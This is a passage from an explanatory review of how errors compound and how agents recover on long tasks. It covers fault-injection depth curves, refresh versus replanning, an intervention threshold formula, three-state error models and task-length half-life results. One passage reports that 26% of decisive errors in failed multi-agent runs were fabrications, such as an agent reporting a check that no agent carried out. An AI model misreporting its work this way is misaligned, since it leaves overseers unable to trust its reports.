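In 93 tasks that the agent normally completed, an immediate refresh raised success by 7.5 points after a stale observation (95% confidence interval −3.2 to 18.3) but lowered it by 6.5 points after a correct one. The gap between these effects was 14 points when the refresh was immediate, 18 when it came after one action, 15 after two and 14 after four. Success did not decline steadily as the delay grew, although four actions may be too short a delay to reveal a decline.

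The average gain also combines runs that refreshing rescued from failure with runs that it caused to fail. After a delay of one action, refreshing stale observations rescued 15 runs and harmed 4. Refreshing correct observations harmed 6 runs and could not rescue any, because all those runs would have succeeded anyway. In a wider set of 106 tasks, including some that the agent normally failed, refreshing rescued 17 runs and harmed 10 when the observations were stale, and rescued 2 and harmed 6 when they were correct.

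Xiao and colleagues also compared a refresh with replanning, in which the agent reconsiders its next actions using only what is already in its context. On 67 tasks, a refresh four actions after a stale observation raised success by 13.4 points, while replanning at the same point raised it by 1.5. When there was no fault, an immediate refresh lowered success by 9.0 points and replanning lowered it by 14.9. Replanning can evidently disrupt a good plan, and it doesn't give the agent the information it needs to recover from a fault.

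However, new information doesn't fully explain the benefit of refreshing. A version that ran the same "look" command but hid the result still raised success by 10.5 points and rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh rescued. The extra action may have been enough to make the agent abandon a failing approach.

The researchers then trained a system to refresh only when it predicted a benefit. On 300 new runs, it raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and harming 2, and it never interrupted a fault-free run. It beat a simpler detector of suspicious observations by 1.0 to 1.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

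### When an intervention is worth the risk

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the balance between rescue and harm as a threshold. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without an intervention, r the share of those failing runs that it would rescue, and d the share of healthy runs that it would disrupt. The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d.

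The intervention helps if p × r is greater than (1 − p) × d. Moving the terms containing p to one side gives p × (r + d) > d, so the condition is

p > d / (r + d).

In the paper, p is the failure rate across a set of tasks. The same rule can guide a decision about one run if p is the predicted chance that this run will fail, but r and d must then be the values for similar runs at the same point. Both values can change as a run goes on, even if the intervention stays the same.

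Suppose the agent in the 40-step example has a budget of 80 steps. A restart after step 8 leaves 72 steps, plenty for another attempt. A restart after step 37 leaves 43, so a few extra steps would put the agent over its budget. The values of r and d below are invented to reflect this, and the last column assumes a 40% predicted chance of failure:

| Intervention | r | d | Threshold | Change in success |
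| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restart after step 8 | 50% | 10% | 17% | +14 points |
| Restart after step 37 | 30% | 40% | 57% | −12 points |
| Rewind three steps after step 37 | 30% | 5% | 14% | +9 points |

At the same 40% risk, the agent should restart if it is early in the run but make a short rewind if it is late. If the agent had unlimited steps and no reason to save them, this argument against restarting late would not apply, because early and late restarts begin from the same clean state.

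### Early interventions in practice

Vasudev and colleagues used a small model, called a critic, to predict whether an agent's run would fail. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The critic rated a failing example as more likely to fail than a successful one 94% of the time. Yet on a set of research questions, undoing actions cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%.

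The threshold correctly predicted that intervening would help Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld. In a 50-task pilot, the interventions rescued about 12% of failing runs and disrupted 56% of healthy ones, which puts the threshold at 82%. The agent's failure rate was above that, at 89%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, warnings raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The disruption rate is based on very few runs, since only about one in nine pilot runs succeeded without help.

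In every disruption the researchers traced, the agent would otherwise have given the right answer within its first two steps. For example, when asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, the agent had the answer immediately. The critic interrupted, the agent began searching, and the search triggered more interruptions until the agent ran out of steps without answering.

The researchers recommend avoiding interventions in the first two steps. But a run that would have ended at step 1 can't be disrupted at step 10, so the finding behind this advice partly reflects how short the successful runs were. It doesn't show that interrupting a 40-step coding task at step 5 is riskier than at step 35.

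Delaying intervention also had opposite effects on the two kinds of task. On the research questions, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time with no intervention, 51% when the critic could undo actions at any step, and 53% when interventions began only after step 5. On the household tasks, warnings and undoing actions both helped when the critic could intervene from the start. But when it could intervene only after step 5, warnings left success at 5.8%, the same as with no intervention, and undoing actions reduced it to 4.3%.

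## What the timing results imply for error compounding

A depth curve shows the effect of one planted fault, but an agent on a long task is likely to make several errors of its own. To predict how often the agent will succeed, we also need to know how often errors occur at each point in the run, and whether one error makes the next more likely or harder to fix.

### Independent steps

The simplest model assumes that a task has N steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability p regardless of what came before, and that one wrong step makes the task fail. The success rate is then p^N. With p = 0.99, the success rate is 67% for the 40-step settings-file task and falls below 50% at 69 steps.

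Now suppose the agent can recover. If it makes an error at a fraction q of steps and recovers from a share R of those errors, the success rate becomes

(1 − q(1 − R))^N.

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step (q = 0.01) and never recovers, its chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. Recovering from half of all errors raises this to 139 steps, and recovering from 90% raises it to 693.

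Success also depends on how errors are distributed among runs, because the same number of errors affects fewer runs when the errors are clustered. Suppose 90% of runs contain no errors, while in the other 10% the agent makes an error at one step in ten. The average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of runs are error-free after 69 steps, compared with half if every run had a 1% error rate.

### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

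Wang and colleagues, in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a model with three states. A clean run contains no outstanding error, a contaminated run contains one that the agent may still fix, and a failed run is beyond repair. At each step:

- A clean run becomes contaminated with probability q.
- A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.
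- A failed run stays failed.

The values q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 are illustrations, not measurements of real agents. Without recovery (r = 0), 11% of runs reach step 100 without failing, and only 5% of all runs are clean at that point. With r = 0.25, these figures rise to 64% and 58%.

A contaminated run recovers with probability r / (r + b) if it has enough steps. With r = 0.25, this is 83%. Such an agent would recover from injected faults at roughly this rate at every injection point except those near the end of the run, when few steps remain.

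### Recovery that changes during the run

The recovery rate in this model can also change partway through a run. The table below compares a constant recovery rate of 0.25 with a rate of 0.40 in one half of a 100-step run and 0.10 in the other. The last two rows also use an error rate of 0.045 in the first half and 0.015 in the second, so more of the errors occur early.

| Recovery rate, first half | Recovery rate, second half | When errors occur | Runs that survive | Runs clean at the end |
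| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | Evenly | 64% | 58% |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | Evenly | 57% | 47% |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | Evenly | 57% | 54% |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | Mostly early | 63% | 58% |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | Mostly early | 52% | 50% |

When errors are spread evenly, an agent with an uneven recovery rate loses more runs than one with a constant rate and the same average, because lowering the rate loses more runs than raising it by the same amount saves. An agent with a constant rate of 0.25 loses 17% of contaminated runs. The loss is 11% at a rate of 0.40 and 33% at 0.10, which averages 22%.

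The order of the two halves doesn't affect survival when errors are spread evenly. It does affect how many runs end clean, because an agent that recovers poorly late in the run leaves more recent errors unfixed. If an unfixed error means the task has failed, as with a wrong settings path, the share of runs that end clean is the better measure of success, and late recovery matters more.

When three quarters of the errors come in the first half, the order also affects survival, and strong early recovery is better on both measures. An agent whose depth curve slopes down can therefore succeed more or less often than one whose curve slopes up, depending on when the errors occur.

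The formal theory of recovery in *Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) leaves out this effect of timing. It predicts an agent's excess losses from a single efficiency score, which combines the agent's success rate over whole runs with their cost, and it assumes that the process generating faults stays the same over time. It also discounts later losses by 10% per step, which is a poor fit for a task that one late mistake can ruin, because a loss at step 35 counts for only 2.5% as much as one at the start.

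### Weighting the depth curve

To estimate recovery from natural errors, a researcher has to weight each point on the depth curve by the share of errors that occur there. Suppose 60% of an agent's errors come early, 25% midway and 15% late. If it recovers from 70% of early errors, 50% of middle ones and 30% of late ones, its overall recovery rate is

0.60 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 59%.

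A second agent with the opposite pattern recovers from 30% of early errors and 70% of late ones, for an overall rate of 41%. An experimenter who injected equal numbers of faults at the three points would measure a 50% recovery rate for both agents.

If errors occur independently, at an average of two per run, and any unrecovered error ruins the task, this difference means that the first agent completes about 44% of its tasks and the second about 31%.

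More generally, let q(d) be the chance of a natural error at step d and R(d) the chance of recovering from it. If errors don't affect one another, the success rate is the product over all steps of

1 − q(d) × (1 − R(d)).

The planted faults also have to resemble the errors they stand for. A depth curve for obvious tool failures gives little information about an agent that typically errs by misreading documents.

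### Where natural errors occur

The available records suggest that early injection points deserve more weight than they get when injections are evenly spaced. Zhao and colleagues found that the median decisive error in failed coding runs occurred at step 7. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the error that caused the failure typically began less than a fifth of the way through. Of these errors, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a check that no agent had carried out.

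The language model Claude labelled these runs, and the researchers did not measure its agreement with people using the same instructions. For 88 of the runs, they compared its labels with a human judgment of the decisive mistake. The labels matched exactly in 40 runs and were within one step of each other in 52. Claude's label was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. Some difference is expected, because Claude looked for the earliest error that led to the failure, while the human annotators looked for the step whose correction would have prevented it.

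A bigger problem is that failed runs contain only part of the evidence. An error that the agent fixes may leave the run successful, so it never enters a collection of failures. With the same 60%, 25% and 15% split of errors as before, the unrecovered errors would look like this:

| Agent | Early | Middle | Late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recovers best from early errors | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Recovers best from late errors | 71% | 21% | 8% |

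Both agents make errors at the same points, but their failures are distributed very differently. If most failures in a collection begin early, the agents may make most of their errors early, recover badly from early errors, or both. Weighting a depth curve by where these failures begin would therefore count recovery twice. A researcher who already has the depth curve can correct for this by dividing the share of failures that begin at each point by the chance of not recovering from an error there, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Labelling errors in successful runs as well would be more direct.

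Some of these runs also stopped early, which shifts the relative position of their errors. In 55% of the 29 annotated runs of one system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter blocked a call and the harness then supplied a final answer that no agent had produced.

### Several faults in one run

Lyu and colleagues tested more directly whether faults compound by planting one, two or three faults of the same type at different turns of their science tasks. If the faults act independently, each added fault should leave the same share of the remaining successes. For example, one false premise left 71% of the successes seen in runs without a fault, so two should leave about 50% (0.71²) and three about 36% (0.71³).

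The table compares this prediction with the observed drop in success rate, in percentage points averaged over eight models. The clean success rates come from the study's main experiment.

| Fault | One fault, observed | Two faults, predicted | Two faults, observed | Three faults, predicted | Three faults, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed terminology | 5.3 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 15.1 | 10.8 |
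| False premise | 26.9 | 46.0 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 60.9 |
| Unsuitable method | 44.8 | 66.7 | 74.4 | 77.5 | 72.5 |
| Contradicted earlier result | 59.2 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 85.7 | 76.2 |

False premises behave almost exactly like independent faults. Repeated contradictions and changes of terminology do less damage than they would if the faults were independent, and with three contradictions this holds for all eight models. This may be because some tasks are resistant to a given type of fault however often it appears. Agents might also become more careful after the first contradiction.

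Only the unsuitable methods clearly do more damage than predicted, and only when there are two of them. Three do slightly less damage than two. For Claude Opus 5, the loss rises from 42 points with one fault to 71 with two, then falls to 43 with three. Adding a third unsuitable method is unlikely to reduce the loss that much, so the tasks where three faults could be injected probably differ from those where two could.

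As with the correlation fault, the single-fault losses for a contradiction and an unsuitable method differ from those in the main experiment. The loss from a contradiction is 59.2 points here and 51.4 in the main experiment, and the loss from an unsuitable method is 44.8 here and 34.0 there. The clean success rates used for those two predictions may therefore be wrong. For changed terminology and false premises, the losses in the two experiments are within 1.5 points of each other, so those predictions are more reliable.

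Injecting the fault of mistaking correlation for causation isn't a useful test of whether errors compound, because one such fault is enough to ruin most tasks. The average loss rises only from 87.7 points with one fault to 90.1 with three. GPT-5.6 lost 86.67 points in all three conditions, probably because a single fault had reduced its success rate to zero.

Overall, these results give little support to the idea that each additional planted fault does more damage than the last. But the experimenters decided when the later faults arrived, so this design doesn't measure whether the first error causes later ones, as it may in an ordinary run.

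### Success on longer tasks

Success rates on tasks of different lengths also help test theories of error compounding. If an agent fails at a constant rate per unit of task length, its success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this half-life model for results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need. Its main measure is the length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

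Under a constant failure rate, an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks that are about a third as long as its half-life, and on 99% of tasks that are 1/69 as long. For example, an agent that completes half of its day-long tasks would fail about one in five tasks that take a third of a day.

METR found that the 50% length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. Chen and colleagues caution against treating this trend as a law, because researchers dispute whether tasks are comparable across generations of models and whether the results apply to messier work. The trend also doesn't show whether newer agents make fewer errors or recover from more of them.

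In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue that success falls faster as tasks get longer than a constant failure rate would predict. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, sorted into four bands by human completion time. Their calculation treats a medium task as twice as long as a short one, and a long task as four times as long as a short one. To support their argument, they cite two models that did worse than predicted.

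Applying the same calculation to all ten models gives a different result. The table continues the pattern by counting very long tasks as eight times as long as short ones:

| Task length | Human time | Average success | Predicted from a constant failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | – |
| Medium | 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 62.1% |
| Long | 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 45.6% |
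| Very long | 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 29.0% |

Six models fell below the prediction on medium tasks, two on long tasks and none on very long ones. Measuring task length in human time instead would make the predicted decline much steeper, because a very long task takes a person at least 24 times as long as a short one. On these figures, the failure rate per unit of length falls as tasks get longer.

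A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make success rates fall more slowly with task length than the overall average would predict, even if agents don't become more reliable as a run goes on. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its short tasks and succeeds 50% of the time on the other half, for an average of 75%. If every task becomes twice as long and the failure rate within each group stays constant, the first group stays at 100% and the second falls to 25%, for an average of 62.5%. Squaring the 75% average would predict 56%.

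The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Khanal and colleagues estimate that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of similar length. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score for partly or fully completed work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

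The researchers attribute the faster decline they report to correlated errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. But if any error ruins the task and the average error rate stays the same, concentrating errors in fewer runs raises the success rate. They also report that, for the model GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent completed the first part of the task rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. This could mean that longer tasks are harder from the start, rather than that errors accumulate.

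They recommend splitting long tasks into short ones, and estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% on very long tasks towards the 92.9% it achieves on short ones. But if a task has four parts that must all succeed, 92.9% success on each gives only 74% overall. Splitting helps if someone checks each part and repeats the ones that failed, which is a form of recovery.

Even a perfect half-life curve would not show how well an agent recovers. In the three-state model with r = 0.25, the share of surviving runs falls to 80% at about step 51 and 50% at about step 153. The ratio of those step counts is close to what a constant failure rate would give. The modeled agent makes an error at 3% of clean steps and recovers from most of its errors. An agent that makes errors at only 0.46% of steps and never recovers would have almost the same curve. A fault-injection experiment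 could easily distinguish the two, because the first agent would usually recover.

### Errors that cause more errors

The product formula for weighting the depth curve assumes that errors don't affect one another. Self-conditioning is one reason to doubt this, and Wang and colleagues cite two more results from agents. In runs of the Toolathlon benchmark, after a tool call departed from the usual successful route, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too, controlling for the model and task. When GPT-4 edited code with the SWE-agent software, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of this drop could be because the edits that failed were harder.

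The depth curve should be applied only to errors that started independently. When an experimenter plants a fault and records whether the agent completes the task, the result already includes the effect of any further errors the fault caused. Suppose each error causes an average of 0.5 more. One initial error then produces two in total, including itself (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2), so if a run contains ten errors, about five of them started independently. Applying the curve to all ten would count much of the damage twice.

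Independent errors can also overlap. In 26 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent made a second error that contributed to the failure but wasn't caused by the first. A depth curve from otherwise clean runs can't predict the outcome in such cases, because the agent may recover from either error alone but not from both. For example, a wrong settings path at step 5 is harder to discover if the agent starts running the wrong tests at step 20.

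An experimenter could measure this by running the settings-file task with the path fault alone, the test fault alone, both, and neither. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% as often with the path fault as with no fault, and 70% as often with the test fault. If the faults act independently, it should succeed 56% as often with both. A result of 40% would mean the faults compound. Moving the second fault from step 20 to step 35 would then show whether the extra damage depends on when that fault occurs.
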